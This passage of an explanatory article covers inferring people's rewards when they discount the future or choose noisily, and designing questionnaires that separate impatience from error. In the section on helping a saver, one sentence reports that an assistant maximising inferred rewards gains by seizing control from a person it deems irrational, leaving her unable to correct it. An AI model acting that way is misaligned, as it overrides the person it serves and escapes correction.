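In many cases, assuming the right kind of departure but the wrong amount still worked better than assuming softmax, as did mistaking a planning limit for a low discount factor, or the reverse. The difference between those two still matters to anyone who wants to help, because a person with a planning limit may want the distant reward as soon as someone points it out, much like the patient forecaster in Gabaix and Laibson's model, while a person who discounts the reward may still not want it.

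### Fixing or fitting the noise level

Some of the damage might come from fixing β at 10. Ghosal and colleagues examined this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* by comparing three observers. One assumed β = 1, one estimated β, and one knew exactly how the simulated person chose. To estimate β, the second observer first watched the person pursue four known sets of rewards, five times each. All three then had to infer an unknown set of rewards from five more observations.

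When the simulated people really followed softmax choice, estimating β worked about as well as knowing it, while assuming β = 1 did much worse with very noisy people. Overestimating β was more harmful than underestimating it, because a single mistake can nearly rule out the true rewards when the assumed β is too high. Suppose a person takes an option that is worse by 2 under their true rewards but better by 2 under a rival set. If the observer assumes β = 1, this choice favours the rival set by about 7 to 1. At β = 5 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, and at β = 0.2 it is only 1.5 to 1. When a person never makes mistakes, a β that is too low does less harm, because the true rewards still fit as well as any others and the observer is merely less certain than they could be.

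Estimating β also improved inference about short-sighted people, but the observer often still did much worse than one who knew the discount factor. The people with γ = 0.1 are the most relevant to the ambiguity between discounting and noise. A softmax model with a suitable β reproduced their behaviour almost perfectly, yet the observer still inferred their rewards badly, because nearly every set of rewards fitted equally well. With γ = 0.1, a reward three steps away keeps only 0.1% of its weight, so it hardly affects what the person does.

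Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who steered through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Estimating β helped in learning from the steering but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost without error. The test was small, and its calibration task relied on giving people a set of rewards to pursue, which an observer can rarely do in ordinary life.

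### When short-sightedness reveals more

Chan and colleagues also looked at the best case, in which the observer knows exactly how the person departs from optimal choice. For seven of the eight departures, at least one setting made rewards easier to infer than optimal behaviour did. But they picked the best setting of each, and many settings made inference harder, so this does not mean that departures usually help.

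Departures from optimal behaviour help identify a person's rewards when an optimal person would act the same way under different sets of rewards. In another grid, one reward is worth 4 and a nearer one is worth either 0 or 1. An optimal person heads for the larger reward in both cases. A person who plans five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so we can tell from their route whether it is worth 0 or 1.

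The effect was strong in a simulated driving task. A driver had to merge into traffic, and the observer had four equally likely sets of rewards to choose between. Complete certainty would have meant an information gain of 1.39.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (1 = same proportions) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
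| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four sets of rewards, so the observer learns almost nothing about which set the driver has. The other two drivers leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed.

Noise can help for a similar reason. An observer learns only which option is better from someone who always takes it, but can also learn how much better it is from how often a softmax chooser makes mistakes. To do this, the observer must already know β, or the planning limit in the driving task. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a driver who leaves the road has a strong desire for speed or isn't thinking far ahead.

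### How errors in the model become errors in the rewards

No model of a person is perfect, and even a slightly wrong one can lead to very wrong inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for cases where actions can vary continuously. For any model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred rewards is more than half the largest possible. This person departs from the model's predictions only at the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

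They also prove a more encouraging result. If D is the average divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the model's, then

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × D.

The number c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the rewards move away from their best values. The result requires c to be positive, which rules out the ambiguities in most of the earlier cases. For instance, three different sets of rewards predicted the same behaviour from the gym member, so c could not be positive there. Hong and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside by assuming that only one set of rewards fits best.

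For an observer who has the wrong discount factor, they prove a limit on D itself:

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ_assumed − γ_true| / ((1 − γ_assumed)(1 − γ_true)).

D therefore shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. But the limit is too loose to show that a given mistake is harmless. With two actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit on D is 20. D would be only 4.5 if a person took an option 99% of the time and the model predicted 1%.

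Assuming the wrong discount factor can lead an observer to underestimate a goal's value by more than half. Suppose a person can stop at a reward of 1 two steps away or walk six steps to a goal worth 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.7, the nearer reward is worth 0.49 to them and the goal 0.35, so they stop early. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.95 and that the person made no mistake concludes that the goal is worth at most 1.23.

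Hong and colleagues ran simulations in three grids with this kind of choice, where the person moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. As the discount factor became more wrong, the model's error and the reward error both grew, but the reward error didn't jump suddenly. They found the same pattern in a spacecraft-landing game, using a model trained to imitate ten real players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The closer the observer's assumptions were to this model, the more accurately the observer located the landing pad the players were aiming for.

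Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. The observer never had to estimate discounting or noise at the same time, so the results do not show how errors spread when one parameter can compensate for another.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

An observer could try to learn from data how a person turns rewards into actions, instead of choosing a model in advance. Shah and colleagues tested this on twelve kinds of simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes, where seven squares held a reward or penalty. Six kinds made no random errors, and the other six were the same kinds with softmax noise added. Both groups included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters.

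The researchers used a neural network that takes a maze and a set of rewards and produces a plan. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, so that it learned how the person plans, and then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In another version, they gave it no known rewards. They first trained it to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted its planning and the reward estimates together.

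Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning a route using the rewards it inferred, then calculating what percentage of the best possible true reward that route would earn.

| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal choice | Network assumes softmax | Learns from known rewards | Learns, starting from optimal | Exact planner assumes near-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
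| Softmax noise only | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive discounter with softmax noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Ignoring discounting did little harm when the simulated person made no errors. Shah and colleagues suggest that a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, even by an odd route. This would not apply to Alice, who stopped for donuts on her way to the café. When a person both discounted and made errors, attributing everything to softmax noise did 21 percentage points worse than learning from known rewards.

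Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's imprecision far outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, but this does not hold for the six noisy people. They base the conclusion on the optimal person, for whom an exact planner scored 98.1% and the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. The comparison is much the same for the other people without noise. For the noisy people, the exact planner averaged 48% and the learning network 92%. A more serious obstacle to learning the bias is that no observer has 7,000 examples of a real person pursuing known utilities.

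Another version of the network had no known rewards and did not start from optimal planning. It predicted the moves of all twelve people in new mazes better than any other method. For the optimal person, it got 72% of moves right, while no other method exceeded 64%. Yet acting on the rewards it inferred earned only about 3% of the possible total.

### Why simplicity does not identify the rewards

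Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain how a method can predict behaviour so well and still get the rewards wrong. They describe a person by a set of rewards and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, every set of rewards fits. For example, all of these descriptions predict that a person will put money aside every month:

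- They want savings and choose well.
- They want to have no savings and always choose the worst option for that.
- They want nothing and save whatever the rewards are.
- They get a reward of 1 for whatever they happen to do, and look no further than the current action.

The last description is the same one that fitted any behaviour of the bus manager with γ = 0. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because each description can be extended to cover them.

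A natural response is to prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this makes matters worse:

1. Any pair of planner and rewards that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour. Its program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
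2. The odd descriptions in the list need almost nothing more. For instance, "wants nothing and does this anyway" takes the program for the behaviour and adds a reward of zero.
3. A sensible description needs more information, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

Simplicity therefore favours the odd descriptions. It also gives no way to distinguish a sensible description from one in which the person has the opposite rewards and pursues them as badly as possible.

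Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove the third step, but they support it by observing that biases vary greatly between situations, people often disagree about what is rational, and philosophers have long looked for a simple rule without success. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible description is very short. They reply that in any ordinary language the operations that create the odd descriptions take only a few lines.

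An observer therefore has to assume something about people that their behaviour can't show. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Even the softmax formula contains one, the requirement that β be at least 0. Without it, we couldn't exclude a person who tries to do badly, because reversing the signs of β and every utility leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

The simulations all depend on such assumptions. Chan and colleagues gave the observer a model of the planner, Hong and colleagues assumed that a single set of rewards fits best, and Ghosal and colleagues used known rewards to measure β. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar mazes. That assumption still permits the mirror image, so they also assumed either that some rewards were known or that the person was close to optimal. Without either of these additional assumptions,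 the network inferred nearly worthless rewards.

Information about how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but an observer who knew how she had decided could tell which she wanted. To do this with a real person, the observer would have to know what the activity in their brain represents.

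### Comparing short clips of behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people may compare two short clips of behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies what such comparisons reveal about rewards and discounting, which depends on how people judge the clips.

In the usual model, a person adds up the rewards within each clip, discounting the later ones, and then makes a softmax choice between the clips. If each clip has only one step, nothing in it is delayed, so the discount factor γ has no effect on the comparison. Every value of γ would fit the data equally well, even with unlimited comparisons. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of this method, which fine-tune language models, treat each clip as a single step.

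Two-step clips can reveal the discount factor under this model. Suppose one-step comparisons have shown that three events are worth 0, 10 and 12 to a person with β = 1. The person then chooses between a clip with the 10 followed by the 0 and a clip with the 0 followed by the 12. The log-odds of choosing the second clip are 12γ − 10, so a person with γ = 0.9 chooses it 69% of the time and a person with γ = 0.5 only 2% of the time. The method is the same as combining questions about immediate money with questions about delayed money.

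Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge a clip just by adding up its rewards. If one clip ends with a car about to hit a wall and another shows a car escaping with a scrape, the first may contain more reward so far, but most people would prefer the second. In their alternative model, people judge each clip by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. The regret of a single step already reflects that step's future consequences, so it also depends on γ.

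They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify the rewards and the discount factor well enough to determine which behaviour is best for the person, but not necessarily well enough to determine each separately. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 30 in the next period is worth 15 now and beats an immediate reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 20 in the next period is worth 18 now and also beats the immediate 10. In a world with only this choice, waiting is best under both descriptions, so the theorem does not guarantee that the observer can tell them apart.

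This is enough for an assistant that accepts the person's own discounting, but one designed to replace that discounting would need the rewards themselves, much as in Skalse and Abate's result about the gym member.

The theorem also assumes that people discount exponentially and can recognise the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from online workers in a delivery game, and the regret model predicted them better than the usual model did. But later rewards in the game counted in full, so the experiment didn't test whether comparisons can reveal a person's discount factor.

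### Three ways to help one saver

Suppose that every payday Nina can take $100 or leave it in an account that pays her $150 a year later. She leaves it on 60% of paydays. As before, we count each dollar as one unit of utility. Two explanations fit her choices equally well. Nina may value next year's money as much as today's and choose very erratically, with β = 0.008. Or she may discount it with k = 0.4 per year, which makes the $150 worth $107 to her, and choose more consistently, with β = 0.057.

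The bank now replaces the account with one that pays only $120, and an assistant has to decide for her. If the assistant accepts the second explanation, it must also decide whether to respect her impatience as a preference or correct it as a bias. In the last row of the table, we assume that her weight of 0.71 is the product of a present-bias factor of 0.8 and a steady discount factor of 0.89, and that the assistant removes only the present bias.

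| How the assistant treats her choices | Weight on money a year away | Smallest payment worth waiting for | Decision about the $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves her impatience as a taste | 0.71 | $140 | Take the $100 |
| Averages out the variation as noise | 1 | Just over $100 | Wait |
| Corrects her present bias | 0.89 | $112 | Wait |

The case for serving Nina's impatience is that she has to live with the result, and an outsider can't easily say how much next year should matter to her. She may have debts, poor health or doubts about the bank. But her preferences may not be stable. If she discounts hyperbolically, she may plan to wait and then change her mind on payday, like the gym member. Serving her impatience then means favouring what she wants on payday over what she wanted the month before.

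Averaging out noise needs less justification, because a slip of attention is not something she wants. If her choices are noisy, she would usually agree with the assistant's decision after thinking carefully. But averaging removes errors only when they go in both directions. If she is really impatient, an assistant that assumes noise will make her wait a year for $101, and more data of the same kind will make it more confident in that decision.

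An assistant that corrects Nina's present bias can appeal to what she says before the money is within reach. If she asks in advance for help with saving, and later regrets the times she spent the money, the correction serves a goal she recognises. But her own judgement is not a perfect guide. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change even with the order of the questions. They also show that an assistant which only maximises a person's inferred rewards gains by taking control whenever it considers the person irrational. If it has mistaken one of Nina's tastes for a bias, she cannot correct it once it has taken control.

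The simulations can't show whether discounting is part of what a person wants, because the researchers had to decide this before running them. Chan, Ghosal, Hong and their colleagues all treat a discount factor below the one they set for the task as a bias, and judge the inferred rewards on that basis. Knox and colleagues instead treat the discount factor and the rewards as jointly determining the best behaviour. They suspect that an algorithm should use the same discounting as the person whose preferences it is learning.

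If the assistant can't tell which explanation is right, it can compare the costs of being wrong. An impatient Nina values the $120 at only $86, so waiting for it would cost her about $14. Taking the $100 would cost a patient Nina $20. If the two are equally likely, waiting is slightly better, provided that a dollar lost counts the same in both cases.

The assistant could also leave the money in the account but let Nina withdraw the $100 at any time in the following week. If she is patient but erratic, she would lose less to passing mistakes if she had to confirm a withdrawal the next day. If she is impatient by taste, she could still take the money after that short delay. If she has present bias, she would probably take it too, so the assistant would have to ask her before payday whether she wanted to give up the right to withdraw.

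## A questionnaire designed to measure discounting and noise separately

With a good questionnaire, the assistant could have found out how impatient and how erratic Nina was before deciding for her. Two offers that differ only in the immediate sum can separate k from β only if all errors are softmax errors. A longer questionnaire can also test that assumption. Suppose a psychologist wants to measure a person with k = 0.02 per day and β = 0.1, again counting each dollar as one unit of utility. This person finds $100 in 30 days exactly as good as $62.50 now.

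### Repeated questions

The simplest way to detect noise is to ask the same question twice. If the person waits with probability P each time, the two answers differ with probability 2P(1 − P). For $55 now or $100 in 30 days, that is 44%. Someone with a fixed discount function and no noise would give the same answer twice within a few minutes, so the psychologist can detect noise without knowing anything about the function.

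The rate of disagreement depends on how close the offer is to the person's point of indifference as well as on β, so it does not measure β by itself. If the offer were $40 now instead of $55, the same person would contradict themselves only 17% of the time. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are, so the psychologist should ask other questions before repeating one.

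Some questionnaires don't record this evidence. Economists often use price lists, in which one payment rises from row to row and a consistent person switches from one payment to the other only once. Switching back and forth is a sign of noise. *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* (Wiegand, 2026) presents a list whose interface allows only one switch. This suits surveys that people fill in every week, but an observer cannot count the contradictions.

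### Less money, later

The psychologist can also offer a choice between $100 now and $80 in 30 days. Someone who wants money has no reason to choose the $80, whatever their discount rate, but someone who always picks the later option out of habit would choose it. To detect a habit of always picking the earlier option, the psychologist can offer $1 now or $1,000 tomorrow. Only a k above 999 per day would justify taking the dollar.

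A few such questions will catch only severe carelessness. A person who answers 20% of questions by coin flip gets each one wrong 10% of the time, so they have a 59% chance of answering five in a row correctly and a 12% chance of answering twenty in a row correctly.

### Large stakes

Someone who chooses $70 today over $100 today 5% of the time could be answering 10% of the questions at random, or could be making softmax choices with β = 0.098. Multiplying both amounts by ten distinguishes these explanations, because the softmax errors would almost disappear while the random errors would stay at 5%.

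*Waiting for it*, a study of discounting and the risk of anorexia, used a model with both kinds of noise, but with a normal curve instead of the softmax one. In such a model, the person answers a fraction r of the questions by coin flip and the rest by comparing values. When one option is far better, comparing values almost always gives the right answer, so the psychologist can estimate r from the errors on those questions and then estimate β from the closer offers.

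People tend to be more patient about larger sums, which researchers call the magnitude effect. Someone who is indifferent between $62.50 now and $100 in 30 days may clearly prefer $1,000 in 30 days to $625 now. The safest high-stakes questions therefore have the same right answer at every discount rate, such as a choice between $1,000 now and $100 in 30 days. People may also answer more carefully when the sums are large, in which case r would be too low for the rest of the questionnaire.

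The table compares what the questions would show if a person had only one source of noise and no magnitude effect.

| Question | Softmax errors | Coin flips | Discount rate that varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close offer, asked twice | Answers often differ | Answers differ as often as for any other offer | Answers often differ |
| The same offer with both sums ten times larger, asked twice | Answers differ less often | No change | No change |
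| Much less money, later | Almost never chosen | Chosen on half of the coin flips | Never chosen |

### Offers on both sides of indifference

To estimate k and β precisely, the psychologist needs offers at the right distance from the point of indifference. At exactly $62.50, the person chooses to wait half the time whatever β is, so their answers carry no information about β. The most informative offers for β are those the person answers the same way about 92% of the time. Here is how precise the estimates would be after 50 answers, split equally between two immediate sums.

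| Immediate sums offered against $100 in 30 days | Standard error of the $62.50 | Standard error of β |
|---|---|---|
| $57.50 and $67.50 | $2.90 | 58% of β |
| $40 and $85 | $4.80 | 21% of β |

Offers close to the person's indifference point are better for estimating k, and distant ones are better for estimating β. The distant offers must lie on both sides of that point, because if the person waits for nearly everything, a lower k with a lower β fits about as well as a higher k with a higher β.

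The psychologist doesn't know the point of indifference in advance, but can measure it roughly and then write new questions. *Model-based experimental manipulation of probabilistic behavior in interpretable behavioral latent variable models* did this in two rounds. It fitted a model to each participant's first-round choices, then created second-round offers that the model predicted the participant would choose with nine probabilities, from 10% to 90%.

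The questionnaire should also include several delays. If the person's discounting is not hyperbolic, a hyperbolic model will get some indifference points wrong, and the estimate of β will fall to account for the surprising answers. If the person almost always answers repeated questions the same way but the fitted β implies frequent contradictions, the discount function is probably wrong.

### Testing the questionnaire on simulated people

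Before giving the questionnaire to anyone, the psychologist can use parameter recovery to check whether it could work. As in the simulations of reward inference, the psychologist simulates answers from people with known values of k and β, fits the model to those answers, and compares the estimates with the true values.

Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, did this for 11 models and three sets of questions from earlier experiments. To make the simulated people realistic, they took the true values from fits to the real participants. They analysed 330,000 sets of simulated answers.

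| Questions | Correlation between true and estimated parameters, exponential and hyperbolic models |
|---|---|
| 27 standard questions, immediate against delayed money | 0.33 to 0.51 |
| 380 questions, $100 now against $120 to $500 in 2 to 38 months | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| 300 questions tailored to each participant, both sums delayed | Poor, with no useful recovery of the discount rate |

The 27 questions come from the monetary choice questionnaire, one of the most widely used in research on addiction. Ballard and colleagues urge extreme caution with estimates from it.

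The tailored questions did badly even though there were many of them. They were designed to produce particular effects, such as greater patience when both rewards are further away. On two-thirds of them, most participants chose the same option at least 85% of the time, and many combinations of parameters fit such one-sided answers.

Parameter estimates were generally less accurate for more complicated models. One such model subtracts a penalty for delay from each reward's utility instead of multiplying the utility by a weight. Even with 380 questions, the estimates of at least one of its parameters had almost no relation to the true values. Yet this model described the real participants' choices best or second best in all three experiments. A model can therefore describe behaviour well even if its individual parameters mean very little.

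A model can also make wrong predictions even when its parameters can be recovered. Another model compares the percentage difference between the sums with the percentage difference between the delays. Ballard and colleagues recovered its parameters fairly well from the 380 questions. But when one reward is immediate, the percentage difference between the delays is always 100%. The model therefore predicts that people don't care whether the other reward comes in two months or in three years, although the real participants clearly did.

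Ballard and colleagues also compared estimates for the same real person from three subsets of 100 tailored questions each. Only five, seven or nine of the 11 models' 37 parameters in total showed a clear correlation, depending on which two subsets they compared. People's preferences may have depended on the type of question, but the estimates may simply have been too imprecise to agree, given how badly these questions did in the simulations.

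### Choosing each question from the previous answers

An adaptive questionnaire looks for the point of indifference as it goes along:

1. Start with a prior probability for every combination of k and β.
2. For each question it could ask, work out how much the answer would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about k and β.
3. Ask the question with the largest expected reduction.
4. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and return to step 2.

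Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.05, and β is 0.1. If the offer is $10 now or $100 in 30 days, the person will almost certainly wait whichever value k has, so waiting raises the probability that k is 0.01 only from 50% to 51%. If the offer is $58 now or $100 in 30 days, waiting raises that probability to 86% and taking the $58 lowers it to 13%, so the computer would ask this question instead.

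*Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020) compared this method with a staircase, which chooses each question by a fixed rule. The staircase first offers $400 now or $800 later. After each choice, it makes the rejected option more attractive, by a smaller amount each time. Participants completed each kind of questionnaire twice in a visit, and the researchers counted how many questions each kind needed before its two estimates of k reached a reliability of 0.9.

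| Participants | Adaptive questions needed | Staircase questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 58 students, first visit | 7 | More than 42 |
| The same students a month later | 6 | 39 |
| 35 patients with a substance use disorder | 11 | 27 |
| 808 online workers | 11 | Not tested |

Between the two visits, the reliability of the adaptive estimates was lower, at about 0.8.

The adaptive method also separated the two parameters better. Among the students, the staircase estimates of k and of the noise scale correlated at 0.47 or higher. With adaptive questions, the correlation was at most 0.25 in both students and patients.

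But β was much less reliable than k, and Ahn and colleagues say they have no satisfying explanation. This may be because the method soon concentrates on offers that the person finds about equally good, and choices between these give little information about β. The computer kept presenting nearly identical hard questions, so the researchers inserted some easy ones to avoid frustrating people.

They also left out participants whose estimates were unusually imprecise, including 71 of the online workers, because these people seemed to have answered very inconsistently. Excluding them makes sense when testing how well the method measures k. But separating impatience from noise matters most for these people, and the reported reliability may be too high for them.

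An adaptive method also relies on its model to choose questions from the start. If the model doesn't allow for random answers, a careless early answer can send the next few questions to the wrong range. The psychologist should therefore include some repeated questions and some in which the later payment is the smaller one, even though the computer would not choose them.

### Borrowing information from other people

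When each person answers only a few questions, researchers often use hierarchical estimation, which assumes that people's parameters come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the individuals. If everything follows a normal distribution, a person's estimate is

w × (estimate from their own answers) + (1 − w) × (group average),

where w is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimation error.

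Suppose the average k in a group is 0.01, and people vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. One member's own answers give an estimate of 0.1 for k, with a standard error of 0.5 on the same scale. Then w is 0.5, and the hierarchical estimate is 0.03. With nine times as many answers, w would be 0.9 and the estimate 0.08.

This usually improves accuracy, because many extreme estimates are partly due to chance. But if this person really has a k of 0.1, the method makes them look more patient than they are. The pull towards the average is strongest for the parameter that the questions measure worst, which is often β. Everyone may then get nearly the same β, which creates much the same problem as assuming a common noise level.

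The estimated group distribution can also be wrong. *Altered learning under uncertainty in unmedicated mood and anxiety disorders*, a commentary on a study of how anxious people learn, warns that when parameters can compensate for each other, the estimated variance between people may be too small. The method then pulls individual estimates too close to the group average, and comparisons between groups may show false differences.

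Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models*, compared three ways to estimate k and β from answers to the 27 standard questions: hierarchical estimation, separate Bayesian estimation for each person, and a neural network trained on 100,000 simulated people. In simulations, all three recovered both parameters about equally well.

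Their recovery was much better than Ballard and colleagues found with the same questions. One likely reason is that their simulated people differed far more from one another, with the middle 95% of discount rates running from about 0.00002 to 2.4 per day. The correlation between estimated and true values depends on how much people vary as well as on the size of the errors. If estimates have a standard error of 0.5, the correlation is 0.71 when people's standard deviation is also 0.5, but 0.99 when it is 3. Simulations with very varied people can therefore make a questionnaire look better than it will be in practice.

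Kvam and colleagues then applied the neural network and the hierarchical method to answers from several hundred real people, many of whom had been dependent on heroin or amphetamines. The two methods agreed almost perfectly on k, but their estimates of choice variability correlated at only 0.55. In a model with an extra parameter for how people perceive time, the hierarchical method gave nearly everyone the same value. The psychologist therefore need not worry much about the fitting method when estimating k from these questions, but an individual's β may depend heavily on it.

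### Measuring the same person again

Nobody knows a real person's true k and β, so researchers check whether the estimates stay similar over time. They often report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from lasting differences between people. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, 90 people answered the 27 standard questions once a week for 12 weeks. The intraclass correlation was 0.93 for k and 0.91 for β.

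Bruder, Scharer and Peters (2021), in *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, found a similar value for k (0.91) but only 0.34 for β. Their 34 participants answered 96 questions on each of three days, more than three times as many per session as in the weekly study.

Bruder and colleagues estimated each session separately, whereas the weekly study used a hierarchical model in which each person had their own average. If one week's answers contained little information about β, the model moved that week's estimate towards that person's estimates from other weeks, which made the 12 estimates more alike. When the researchers ignored which sessions belonged to which person, the reliability of every parameter fell. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* likewise found that pooling data across people and sessions gave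 the highest reliability in a learning task.

Some of the difference may also be real. Bruder and colleagues held one session in an ordinary laboratory, one in a virtual café and one in a virtual casino, and people chose more consistently in the café. Still, a psychologist with a single session can't use answers from a person's other weeks to improve the estimate, so the 0.91 for β is a poor guide to how well 27 answers measure it.

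Reliability can also be high even when people change. In the weekly study, people became more consistent and their discount rates fell with practice, and each change accounted for about a fifth of the variation over time. The changes were largest at the start, but leaving out the first session did not remove them. People also chose less consistently on days when they were in a better mood. The intraclass correlations were still high because people differed from one another much more than they changed. Wiegand and two co-authors also found systematic changes in discounting over several weeks, which a single measurement would miss.

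A psychologist who wants to compare someone before and after a treatment therefore needs an untreated group that answers the questionnaire the same number of times. Otherwise, practice alone could make the treatment seem to reduce both impatience and noise.

### Why a reliable estimate can be wrong

An estimate can be reliable and still be wrong if the same error affects it every time. Suppose the person with k = 0.02 and β = 0.1 also answers 20% of questions by coin flip, and the psychologist offers only $20 or $40 now against $100 in 30 days. The person chooses to wait 89% of the time when the immediate offer is $20 and 82% when it is $40. A softmax model fits these rates exactly with k at about 0.001 and β at 0.027. With enough questions, the psychologist would get these numbers every month and conclude that the person was extremely patient and rather erratic.

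Unlike the method in the memory experiment, the softmax model has a noise parameter, but it models the wrong kind of noise. The coin flips make this person look too patient rather than too impatient.

The psychologist can correct the estimate of k by offering immediate sums of $40 and $85, which lie on either side of the point of indifference. The coin flips then affect both equally, although β still comes out at 0.07 instead of 0.1. If the psychologist also asks high-stakes questions that offer less money later than now, the person gets 10% of them wrong, which shows that r is 20%. Including r in the model then gives the correct β as well.

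Asking more of these questions would not correct other errors, such as treating money as utility or mistaking imprecise forecasts for discounting. To investigate these, the psychologist needs a different kind of evidence, such as choices between immediate gambles, responses to offers of commitment, or behaviour in an environment where the same actions have different consequences.
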